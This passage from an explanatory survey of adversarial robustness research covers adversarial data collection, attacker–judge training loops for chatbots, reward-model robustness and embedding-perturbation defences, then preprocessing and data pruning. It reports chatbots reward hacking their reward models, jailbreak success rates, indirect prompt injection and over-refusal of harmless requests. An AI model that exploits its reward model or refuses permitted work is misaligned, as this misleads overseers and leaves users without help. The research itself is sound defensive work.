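| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| Existing datasets and all three rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |

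Adversarial examples improved accuracy even when the training set stayed the same size. When Nie and colleagues replaced ordinary examples with an equal number of adversarial ones, accuracy on first-round development examples rose from 48.0% to 73.3%, and SNLI accuracy stayed at about 93%. Examples that had fooled the model were much more useful for training when their labels had been verified, especially in later rounds.

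These test examples were new, but they came from the same rounds as the training data. Training on earlier rounds helped only a little on later ones. BERT, which had been a target only in the first round, scored 28.8% on the third-round test with no adversarial training data and 33.4% after training on the first two rounds. It reached 46.1% only when the training data also included third-round examples.

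Some of the improvement may also have come from patterns in how the hypotheses were written. A version of RoBERTa given the hypotheses without the passages scored 46.3% and 42.8% on the second and third rounds, almost as much as the full model. Nie and colleagues attributed this small gap to the difficulty of the tests. On stress tests built by other researchers, the new data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6% but barely changed its accuracy on negation.

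### A randomized comparison

The ordinary examples in that comparison came from other projects, with different passages and writers. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed this difference by assigning writers at random to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model involved. All three groups saw the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions for each and marked the answers in the text. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and the adversarial writers earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and collected more than 150,000 questions.

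The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first contained the questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of questions by the adversarial writers, and the third was a random sample of questions by the ordinary writers. Both samples had the same number of questions per passage as the first set. This separated the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding.

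The table shows how often RoBERTa's answers exactly matched the reference after training on each set. The first two tests contain adversarial questions from an earlier project. SQuAD, NewsQA and BioASQ are ordinary question sets from other sources. DROP is also from another source, but it contains adversarially collected questions.

| Training questions | Adversarial test, RoBERTa as target | Adversarial test, BERT as target | SQuAD | NewsQA | BioASQ | DROP |
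|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, successful only | 21.9% | 30.2% | 60.0% | 33.8% | 35.6% | 34.1% |
| Adversarial, random selection | 21.3% | 31.3% | 65.4% | 39.5% | 40.4% | 38.1% |
| Ordinary | 12.8% | 20.0% | 66.4% | 44.0% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

Training on adversarial questions helped on adversarial tests, including those written against a different target, but training on ordinary questions usually worked better on other tests. The difference was larger for BERT. Ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of 12 test sets from other sources, and the gain was more than ten percentage points on six of them. Adding the new questions to 23,100 existing ones narrowed the gap on some datasets but did not remove it. With the combined set, BERT scored 57.0% on SQuAD when the added questions were ordinary and 47.6% when they were successful adversarial ones.

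Keeping only the successful questions generally made the results worse. The bonus gave writers a reason to repeat the kinds of questions that succeeded, which changed the mix. Among the validation questions, 148 ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 103 randomly chosen adversarial ones and 50 successful ones. Writers may have asked for dates less often because BERT was good at finding them. A model trained only on its predecessor's failures sees fewer of the questions the predecessor could already answer.

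This also explains how Kaushik and colleagues could find a drop in performance where Nie and colleagues had found none. The combined training set in *Adversarial NLI* contained a large share of ordinary data, and the ordinary tests came from the same sources as that data.

### Training against attackers and judges

A chatbot's answer is free text, so there is no single correct label to compare it with. Adversarial training for such a model needs an attacker that writes prompts, a target that answers them and a judge that decides whether each answer is acceptable. The target then trains on the prompts it failed, paired with better answers. It can lower its training loss by refusing everything, so a good test also has to count refusals of harmless requests and measure general ability.

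*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) was an early use of the loop. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was physically injured. The researchers trained the classifier on an initial set of stories, then used adversarial training to correct failures that ordinary training might not reveal. Performance on the ordinary dataset did not fall. They presented the work as an initial project and hoped that later methods would be reliable enough to prevent even a single catastrophic failure.

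The simplest version of the loop collects one fixed set of attacks and trains the target model on it. As with image classifiers, the target's weaknesses change during training, so the stored attacks no longer match them.

In self-play, the attacker changes along with the target. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a single model for both roles. The model writes an adversarial prompt as the attacker, answers it as the defender and receives rewards based on a separate model's judgement. The game is zero-sum, so a gain for one role is an equal loss for the other. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither role can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender will give a safe answer to any prompt.

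That guarantee depends on training reaching the equilibrium, which may not happen, and on a judge that recognises unsafe answers. It also covers only safety, so a model that refused every request would satisfy it. In experiments on five models from the Llama and Qwen families, self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse by a measure of sentence similarity. In the best case across 14 benchmarks, it improved the safety of models already trained with human feedback by 95%.

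### When the judge is under attack

The judge in such a loop is often a reward model, which scores each answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot learns to produce answers that score highly. If bad answers can earn high scores, the chatbot will learn to write them, which is a form of reward hacking. In effect, the chatbot is an attacker that adapts to the reward model throughout training.

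In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained reward models to resist adversarial attacks. They also tested retrievers, which search a collection for passages relevant to a query, and rerankers, which sort the results. All these models assign scores, so an attack clearly succeeds when an irrelevant or rejected text outscores a relevant or preferred one.

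For most attack types, the method alters each training text once and adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

w · max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

Here s(x) is the score of the original text, s(x′) is the score of the altered text, and w weights the penalty. If an alteration raises the score from 1.0 to 1.4, the penalty is 0.16w. If it lowers the score, there is no penalty. The researchers tried random edits to characters and words, token swaps guided by the model's gradient, and inserted sentences. They also trained with a one-step version of PGD applied to the token embeddings.

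The table gives attack success rates for a reward model with 3 billion weights. The test searched through 256 candidate texts at each step, for up to 512 steps. The natural-sounding swaps came from a language model that fills in blanks, and none of the training methods had used this kind of attack. The accuracy column shows how often the reward model agreed with human or benchmark preferences on unaltered answers.

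| Adversarial training | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Natural-sounding swaps | Inserted sentences | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Random edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
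| All four combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Combined training gave the broadest protection, but the new attack still succeeded 97% of the time, though the average number of edits it needed rose from 48.6 to 83.1. Training against one type of attack could weaken protection against another. In rerankers, training on inserted sentences reduced the success rate of that attack from 21.1% to 0.2%, but the success rate of gradient-guided swaps rose from 97.9% to 100%. General ability held up, and combined training slightly improved the average search scores of both retrievers and rerankers. These models only assign scores, so they cannot needlessly refuse requests.

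Inserted text is a practical threat to systems that read outside material, such as an assistant that reads web pages or emails for a user. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concerns attacks that hide instructions in such material. Tamber and colleagues mostly inserted unrelated sentences instead of instructions, so their results apply only partly to these attacks. They do suggest that a defence against word swaps should not be expected to stop insertions.

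A short search can make these defences look much better than they are. When the search for random edits was limited to 128 steps, with fewer candidates at each step, strong adversarial training cut attack success on a retriever from 72.2% to 9.3%. With the full search, the same training cut success only from 99.7% to 78.0%.

Tamber and colleagues also tested the reward models against a different attacker, a chatbot in training. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, against an ordinary reward model and another against a reward model with combined adversarial training. The second chatbot drifted less from its original behaviour. Another language model compared the two chatbots' answers and preferred the second's in 46.1% of cases and the first's in 39.9%, with the rest tied. With a weaker penalty on drift, the margin was smaller, at 46.3% to 42.6%. The comparison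 rated helpfulness and safety together, so it does not show whether needless refusals changed.

### Perturbing the model's internal representation

Searching for harmful text at every training step takes a lot of computation. Continuous adversarial training avoids the search by perturbing embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model converts its tokens into. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts, so gradient attacks work on them much as they do on pixels. The perturbed embeddings may not match any real text, so the method relies on the protection carrying over to attacks made of words.

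Xhonneux and colleagues introduced two versions in 2024. The first, CAT, uses harmful requests x, each with a desired safe response y and an undesired response ŷ. An attack finds a perturbation δ that makes the undesired response more likely, and training then lowers

L = log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y | x + δ)

where f gives the probability of a response. CAT also trains on ordinary requests with useful answers, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. The other version, CAPO, has no such dataset and instead discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. A later method, MixAT, combines embedding perturbations with rewritten prompts.

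Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, kept these attacks but changed how the losses are combined. Their method, WARDEN, gives harder examples more weight. Within a batch, the weight of example i is

exp(Lᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ/τ)

Suppose three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 4. An ordinary average gives each a weight of 33%. WARDEN gives the hardest example 40% when τ = 10 and 91% when τ = 1. It can learn τ gradually or recalculate it for each batch. A limit on how far the weights can move from equal keeps a few examples from dominating.

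The tests used 40 harmful requests, made directly or with one of three types of written attack. CAT and CAPO were trained on embedding perturbations rather than written attacks. The table shows average attack success, the share of 40 simple harmless requests that the model handled properly, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The researchers retrained CAT and CAPO with public code and used the released version of MixAT.

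| Model | Adversarial training | Attack success | Harmless requests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 85.6% | 100% | 59.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 7.5% | 90% | 57.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6% | 97.5% | 58.2% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO with WARDEN, recalculated τ | 12.1% | 47.5% | 56.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 1.3% | 97.5% | 57.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT with WARDEN, learned τ | 0% | 100% | 57.4% |
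| Llama-3-8B | None | 5.0% | 100% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 6.3% | 100% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT with WARDEN, learned τ | 0% | 65% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT with WARDEN, recalculated τ | 4.5% | 100% | 64.0% |

Training with embedding perturbations greatly reduced attack success on Zephyr-7B, which had little resistance beforehand, but lowered its MMLU score by one to two points. Llama-3-8B already resisted most attacks, and CAT did not improve on that. WARDEN reduced attack success further in most comparisons, but sometimes by making the model refuse too much. The Llama-3-8B model that resisted every attack also failed on 14 of the 40 harmless requests. MixAT with WARDEN did not have this problem on Zephyr-7B.

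Small differences between these methods mean little, because with 40 requests, one request changes an attack's success rate by 2.5 points. Results also varied between versions of the same method. The most effective type of attack succeeded on 2.5% of requests against the released CAT version of Llama-3-8B, but on 22.5% against the retrained one. The choice of weights could matter as much as the choice of method. On Mistral-7B, CAPO alone allowed 44.1% of attacks to succeed. Adding WARDEN cut this to 20.6% when τ was recalculated for each batch, but one setting with a fixed τ gave 53.6%, worse than no reweighting. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues caution that extra weight on known hard examples does not guarantee protection against very different attacks.

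The weak results of PGD on reward models may be compatible with the large gains on chatbots, because the tests differed. Tamber and colleagues used one gradient step and tested against a very long search for higher scores, while the chatbot tests measured how often a model produced harmful answers. Whether protection carries over from embeddings to words depends on the task and on how hard the attacker searches.

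### What model size adds

Larger language models are usually more capable, but without adversarial training they are not consistently harder to attack. Tamber and colleagues tested three public reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which had learned from 26 million pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The middle model resisted edits best:

| Weights | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Natural-sounding swaps | Inserted sentences |
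|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation an attack on a chatbot needed. It compared Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion weights and found similarly inconsistent results, with the benefit of size depending on the type of attack.

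*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested adversarial training on several model families, using classification tasks such as spam detection, where needless refusals do not arise. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to gain robustness, but more computation overall. If a model ten times as large took ten times the computation per example and needed a third as many examples, for instance, it would use more than three times the computation in total.

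The study also compared the computation used for adversarial training with the computation an attacker needed to succeed on 2% of inputs. The attacker had the advantage at every model size, because doubling the defender's computation less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. If the attacker's computation grew with the square root of the defender's, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much to double the amount the attacker needed. Larger models and more adversarial training did shift the results in the defender's favour. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* therefore suggests that defenders might gain the advantage in the long run, but that is an extrapolation beyond the models it tested.

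## Rescaling and transforming inputs before training

Preprocessing applies the same rule to every input before it reaches the network, both in training and in use. The rule can be as simple as dividing every pixel value by 255. Good preprocessing can make training much faster. Its effect on robustness is easy to misjudge, because after inputs are rescaled, the same numerical limit on an attacker's perturbation allows a different amount of change to the original input.

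Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Efficient Backprop*, collected practical tricks for training neural networks and explained why they work. For inputs, they advised centring each feature by subtracting its average, scaling the features to similar variances, and removing correlations between them where possible. Whitening does all three. It finds the main directions in which the data vary and rescales the data along each one so that the variances are equal.

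### How input scale affects training speed

The effect is easiest to calculate for least squares, where a linear model has one weight per feature and the loss is the mean squared error. If the features are centred, the loss forms a bowl over the space of weights. The bowl is steep in directions where the data vary a lot and shallow where they vary little. *Why Momentum Really Works*, an interactive article on optimisation, derives how gradient descent behaves in such a bowl. Along a main direction with variance λᵢ, each step of size α multiplies the remaining error in the weights by

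1 − αλᵢ

The step size has to stay below 2/λ_max, or the error along the widest direction grows. A step that small barely reduces the error along the narrowest direction. The best fixed step, 2/(λ_min + λ_max), balances the two, and the slowest errors then shrink at each step by the factor

(κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ = λ_max/λ_min

The ratio κ is the condition number of the covariance matrix, which lists the variances and covariances of the features.

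Two centred features with variances 100 and 1 and a correlation of 0.9 have a covariance of 0.9 × 10 × 1 = 9. The variances along their two main directions are 100.8 and 0.19, a ratio of about 535, so the error shrinks by less than 0.4% per step. The table gives the number of steps needed to reduce the error to a hundredth of its starting value.

| Preprocessing | Largest and smallest variance | κ | Factor per step | Steps |
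|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring only | 100.8 and 0.19 | 535 | 0.9963 | about 1,230 |
| Scaling each feature to unit variance | 1.9 and 0.1 | 19 | 0.9 | about 44 |
| Whitening | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Scaling removes the difference in units but leaves the two features correlated, so the data remain spread out along one diagonal and narrow across it. Whitening also removes the correlation, so a single step of size 1 reaches the best weights. These step counts are for reducing the error in the weights. The loss depends on the square of that error, so reducing the excess loss a hundredfold takes about half as many steps as reducing the error by the same factor.

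Centring can matter even more than scaling. Suppose a model has a constant term and a single feature with mean 10 and variance 1. Without centring, the feature is almost proportional to the constant, so gradient descent is slow to separate their effects. The condition number κ, now calculated from average products instead of covariances, is about 10,400, and the same reduction in error takes roughly 24,000 steps. Centring the feature reduces κ to 1.

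Preprocessing matters less with a better optimiser. Momentum adds part of the previous step to the current one, and with the best settings it replaces κ with √κ in the formula. The unscaled features in the table would then need about 53 steps instead of 1,230, and the scaled ones about 10 instead of 44.

These exact counts do not apply to deep networks, where the curvature of the loss changes as the weights change. Hidden layers can also receive badly scaled values, because each one takes the outputs of the layer before it. Batch normalisation addresses this by recentring and rescaling each unit's values inside the network, using their mean and variance over the current batch. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, note that batch normalisation has largely replaced whitening in machine learning.

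Batch normalisation scales each unit separately, so it leaves correlations between units in place. A normalisation layer after the first layer also cannot undo a large difference in scale between two input features. Centring and scaling the inputs therefore remain useful for mixed data such as census records. Scaling each pixel of a photograph separately changes less, because the pixels already share one range.

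### What whitening removes

Whitening still speeds up the training of networks without normalisation layers. Wadia and colleagues trained three-layer fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 until they reached a fixed training accuracy. On large training sets, whitening cut the number of epochs needed by a factor of about 100. But the networks trained on whitened images did worse on new images, and the researchers proved why this should be expected.

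Their proof concerns any network whose first layer is fully connected and starts from random weights with no preferred direction. Let X be the matrix of n training inputs with d features each, and let Z = WX be the outputs of the first layer. A gradient step with learning rate η changes these outputs to

Z − η (∂L/∂Z) K, where K = XᵀX

Each entry of K is the inner product of a pair of training inputs, which measures how similar they are. The inputs affect this update only through K, and the predictions on test images also depend only on inner products between images. Information in the data that is not reflected in these products cannot help the network generalise.

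If there are no more examples than features, whitening turns K into the identity matrix, so every image has the same length and an inner product of zero with every other image. A picture of a cat is then no more similar to another picture of a cat than to a picture of a truck. When Wadia and colleagues computed the whitening from the training and test images together, accuracy in this regime fell to chance. In practice, people compute it from the training images alone. A network can then still classify a new image by its similarity to the training images, but it generalises less well than without whitening.

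When a dataset has more examples than features, whitening removes only part of the information. Under the formula of Wadia and colleagues, about 149 million numbers describe everything usable in 50,000 CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 values each, and at most 144 million do after whitening. This count does not measure how useful each number is, so a small reduction can still hurt performance. The theory predicts little harm when examples greatly outnumber features, but on CIFAR-10 a 20% gap in performance remained at the largest dataset size, with roughly ten times as many examples as features.

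The linear example suggests how whitening can remove the protection that early stopping gives against fitting noise. Without whitening, gradient descent learns the high-variance directions first. By the time it has learned 99% of the weight along the direction with variance 100.8, it has learned only about 1% of the weight along the one with variance 0.19. If the first direction carries the signal and the second mostly noise, stopping early fits the signal but little of the noise. Whitening makes gradient descent learn both at the same rate, so stopping early no longer leaves out the noise.

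WideResNets also generalised worse on whitened images, although the proof does not cover their convolutional first layer. Their accuracy began to recover at smaller dataset sizes than the theory predicts for fully connected networks. Wadia and colleagues suggest that the architecture's built-in knowledge about images can partly make up for the lost information.

Second-order optimisers have a similar effect without changing the data, because they use the curvature of the loss to equalise progress in all directions. In a small convolutional network, Gauss–Newton took about a hundredth as many steps as gradient descent to reach its best validation loss, but its test loss was higher. The computation per step also grew with the cube of the number of weights. Le Cun and colleagues had already judged most classical second-order methods impractical for large networks.

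A weaker version can keep much of the speed without the damage. When Wadia and colleagues blended the curvature matrix about equally with the identity matrix, the optimiser needed fewer steps than gradient descent and reached a lower test loss on a subset of 10,240 images. Whitening can be softened similarly by dividing by √(λᵢ + 1) instead of √λᵢ, which gives κ ≈ 6.2 and about 14 steps in the two-feature example. The wide direction stays wider than the narrow one, so training still learns it first.

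### Rescaling and the attacker's budget

This speed does not by itself make a network robust. The earlier linear classifier has weights (2, −1, 0.5), and an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can lower its score by 1.05. Multiplying all inputs by 10 and dividing all weights by 10 gives the same classifier. The attacker's changes to the original inputs also grow tenfold, so the budget in the new units is 3, and the score still falls by 3 × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 1.05.

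Someone who forgot to convert the budget would allow a change of only 0.3 in the new units, so the score would fall by 0.105 and the classifier would look ten times as robust as before. The same mistake can happen with photographs. If software divides pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25, a budget of 8/255 applied after the division amounts to 2/255 in the original image.

Rescaling can still change robustness indirectly, because training may produce different weights. Whitening the two features shrinks the wide direction by a factor of ten and stretches the narrow one by 2.3. A network can then rely on the narrow direction with much smaller weights than before, even though a small change in the original units is enough to disturb the signal along that direction. Whether training leads to this depends on the data, so finding out requires attacking the trained network within the original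 perturbation budget.

### Images with the same meaning but different robustness

Changes that go beyond rescaling can alter robust accuracy far more than clean accuracy. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) created versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 that a person would label the same way as the originals. For each version, they trained one network on clean images and another with PGD adversarial training. They tested each network on the version it was trained on, with the budget fixed in the new pixel units.

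MNIST digits are nearly black and white, while photographs contain many intermediate values. To make the digits more like photographs, the researchers blurred each one with an averaging filter and kept the brighter of the original and blurred values at each pixel. They did the opposite to CIFAR-10 by saturating the images, which moves pixel values towards 0 or 1:

x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

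At p = 2 the image stays the same, and as p grows it approaches pure black and white in each colour channel. A pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at p = 4 and 0.91 at p = 16.

The table gives the results under PGD attacks with a budget of 0.3 for the digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Version of the dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
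|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to black and white | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, filter width 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, filter width 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 (lower contrast) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
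| CIFAR-10, pure black and white per channel | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Changing the CIFAR-10 images from the originals to those with p = 16 lowered the clean accuracy of ordinary training by about two points, while robust accuracy rose by 36. The strongest smoothing of MNIST lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points and robust accuracy by 12. Ding and colleagues used PGD rather than AutoAttack, so the robust accuracy figures may be too high, but a weak test alone is unlikely to explain a 36-point difference on one dataset.

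One possible reason is that saturation moves ambiguous pixel values apart while the attacker's budget stays the same. In the original images, an attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, can push a value of 0.51 below the midpoint of 0.5. With p = 16, that value becomes 0.81, which is far too high for the same budget to push below the midpoint.

Ding and colleagues tested two possible explanations for why some versions of a dataset produced more robust models, but neither fully explained the differences. The first was that saturated pixels lie close to 0 or 1, where the valid range cuts off some perturbations and leaves the attacker less room. But when the researchers let perturbations leave the valid range, robust accuracy on the black-and-white CIFAR-10 images changed only from 79.7% to 79.4%. The second was the distance between images of different classes, which tended to be larger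 in the versions that produced more robust models. The researchers reduced the contrast of the original and black-and-white digits until these distances matched those of the digits blurred with a filter of width 5. Distance could not account for the remaining differences in robust accuracy, which was 89.6% on the blurred digits, 94.9% on the reduced-contrast originals and 98.5% on the reduced-contrast black-and-white digits.

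Their theory at least shows that clean and robust accuracy need not move together. An invertible transformation loses no information, so it leaves the best possible clean accuracy unchanged, but it can sharply reduce robust accuracy. Suppose the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label depends only on whether the first pixel is above 0.5. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to ε succeeds on a share 2ε of the images, or about 6% at ε = 8/255. If the label instead depends on whether the average of all the pixels is above 0.5, a perfect classifier still exists, but Ding and colleagues proved that its robust error is at least 1 − 1/(4dε²) for d pixel values. That is about 92% for images the size of CIFAR-10's. The average of so many values is nearly always close to 0.5, so an attacker can push it across the threshold by changing each pixel only a little.

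Gamma correction, a standard adjustment of exposure, barely affected clean accuracy after ordinary training on CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, however, both clean and robust accuracy varied widely with the gamma setting. The same training method could therefore appear better or worse depending on the lighting or the camera software.

Changing a dataset can make ordinary classification harder but robust classification easier. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, ordinary training gave 92.7% clean accuracy and adversarial training gave 65.3% robust accuracy. When Ding and colleagues reduced the pictures to their outlines, clean accuracy fell to 88.3% but robust accuracy rose to 86.6%. Robust accuracies from different datasets are therefore a poor guide to which training method is better, even at the same nominal perturbation budget. A fair comparison uses the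 same images and preprocessing for every method.

### Rounding and compression as defences

Because robust accuracy is high on saturated images, saturating, rounding or compressing every photograph before classifying it might seem a useful defence. Guo and colleagues proposed defences of this kind in 2018, including JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which rounds pixel values to a few levels. The idea is plausible because adversarial perturbations are small and rounding removes small changes. Eight evenly spaced levels are about 36 apart on the scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel that an attacker moves by 8 will often still round to the same level.

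Rounding can enlarge changes to pixels close to a threshold. A value just below the threshold needs to move by only one or two to reach the next level, and rounding turns this into a change of 36. If pixel values were spread evenly, about 44% would lie within 8 of a threshold. Rounding would enlarge the change at these pixels to more than four times the original budget, while blocking the attacker at the other 56%. An attacker who knows about the rounding can concentrate on the pixels near a threshold.

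Standard attacks make rounding the inputs look like a stronger defence than it is. Rounding has zero gradient almost everywhere, so PGD lacks the gradient it needs. Attacks prepared on a copy of the network without the rounding step also do badly, because they choose perturbations without regard to the rounding thresholds.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke these defences the same year in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Their attack works as follows:

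1. Apply the real rounding or compression to the current image and run the result through the network.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the transformed image.
3. Use that gradient as if the transformation had left the image unchanged, and update the original image within the budget.
4. Repeat with the real transformation.

The substitute gradient is slightly wrong, but it usually points in a useful direction because a rounded or compressed image looks much like the original. If the defence includes a random step, such as a random crop, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

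Black-and-white digits are an exception, because an attacker cannot get around the rounding. If every pixel is exactly 0 or 1 and the budget is 0.3, an attacked black pixel is at most 0.3 and an attacked white one at least 0.7, so rounding at 0.5 restores the original image exactly. With this rounding step in front of it, the ordinarily trained network in the table would keep its 98.5% accuracy under any attack within the budget. Ding and colleagues also trained a network with a method that gives a mathematical guarantee on the maximum error under any attack within the budget. The guaranteed maximum was 3.00% on the black-and-white digits, compared with 37.70% on the original digits.

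It matters whether the attack comes before or after the rounding. Ding and colleagues treated each altered version as a new dataset, so the attacker changed images that were already black and white. A real attacker usually changes the photograph before the defender rounds it. Most MNIST pixels start close enough to 0 or 1 to stay on the same side of 0.5, apart from some grey ones at the edges of the strokes. Photographs, however, have many values near 0.5, which even a small attack budget can push across. The 79.7% robust accuracy on black-and-white CIFAR-10 images therefore does not carry over to a classifier that applies the same rounding to attacked photographs. Rounding CIFAR-10 images also lowers the clean accuracy of ordinary training from 95.0% to 80.3%.

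### Random transformations against common corruptions

Random transformations vary the training images so that the network learns to ignore such changes. They aren't meant to remove a perturbation from a test image. Simple versions crop, flip or rotate each image at random. This approach suits common corruptions, which aren't chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses.

AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines several transformations in one image. It sends the original through a few short chains of random operations, such as a rotation followed by a reduction in the number of colours, and blends the results:

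x_mix = m · x + (1 − m) · (w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + w₃c₃(x))

Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the chains, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are random weights that add up to 1, and m is a random share for the original image. Blending creates a wide variety of images but keeps them recognisable, which a long series of strong operations might not. An extra loss term penalises differences between the network's predictions for the original and for two such mixtures. Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that closely resembled the test corruptions and still found lower error on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

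The method needs no attack during training. Processing three versions of each image takes about three times the compute of ordinary training, or a third of what ten-step PGD with TRADES needs.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested how far training on altered images carries over to new alterations. The researchers took ResNet-50 networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them for three more epochs on ImageNet photographs, half of them overlaid with semi-transparent geometric patterns. One network trained on a fixed pattern in a single colour scheme, another on the same pattern in two colour schemes, and a third on random patterns in two colour schemes.

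In a test with ten easily distinguished classes, six people still averaged more than 93% accuracy when the patterns were at their highest opacity. Other networks often lost much of their accuracy at the lowest opacity, but the network trained on a single fixed pattern did substantially better. When Zimmerli and colleagues tested the three retrained networks on new patterns, the protection carried over to different shapes and arrangements but not to different colours. Geometric patterns are more regular than most common corruptions, so the result applies only indirectly to blur or noise. But it suggests that training on patterns that vary in one respect, such as shape, may not protect a network against changes in another.

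## Choosing and reusing examples to shorten training

Besides preprocessing the inputs, researchers can shorten training by using fewer of them, because an example adds little once a network has learned many others like it. Data pruning discards the less useful examples, either once before training or repeatedly during it. Online batch selection picks the most useful examples from a larger random sample at every step. In adversarial training, most of the compute goes into the attack, so attacking only some of the examples or reusing perturbations from earlier epochs can also save time.

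### Scores and the trouble with hard examples

Choosing examples requires a score for each one. The simplest is the current loss, which is high for examples the network has not yet learned. The margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so a margin near zero means the example lies close to the decision boundary. Gradient agreement measures whether training on an example would move the weights in the same direction as the average update for its batch. A fourth score compares the network's loss on an example with that of a reference model.

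Choosing the examples with the highest loss tends to select faulty ones. A photograph of a shirt labelled "trousers" keeps a high loss however much the network learns about clothes, because no other photograph supports that label. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, tested this by giving 10% of training examples random labels. Selecting by loss or gradient size picked far more of these examples than random selection did. On CIFAR-10 with the random labels, training on high-loss examples reached 28% accuracy, compared with 85% for random selection.

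Examples can also be hard because they are unusual. Mindermann and colleagues made a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20 of the 100 classes supplied 80% of the images. Selection by loss favoured the rare classes, although these would seldom appear when the model was used.

Even when all labels are correct, the best examples to keep depend on how much data there is to begin with, as *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) showed. It is better to keep the hard examples when data are plentiful and the easy ones when data are scarce. Two clusters of points with a straight boundary between them give an intuition for this. With only a few points, the positions of those nearest the boundary depend heavily on chance, so they are a poor guide to its direction, while typical points from each cluster fix it at least roughly. With thousands of points, the rough direction is already clear, and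 only points near the boundary can refine it.

Results on ImageNet fit this pattern. *Partial Forward Blocking* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared data-pruning methods on a ResNet-50 that reached 76.4% accuracy with all the data. One method, EL2N, scores examples by the average size of several networks' prediction errors. With 30% of the images removed, EL2N gave 74.3% accuracy and random pruning gave 72.2%. With 70% removed, EL2N fell to 54.8%, below the 65.9% of random pruning.

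Hard examples can be a poor choice even when the dataset is large, because large web collections contain many faulty labels. In *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*, Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) trained models on about a billion image-caption pairs. Selecting the pairs with the highest loss helped a little when they discarded half of the candidates, but the results quickly got worse when they discarded more.

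### RHO-LOSS

Mindermann and colleagues designed RHO-LOSS, short for reducible holdout loss, to skip faulty and unusual examples as well as those already learned. It works as follows:

1. Train a small reference model on a separate holdout set.
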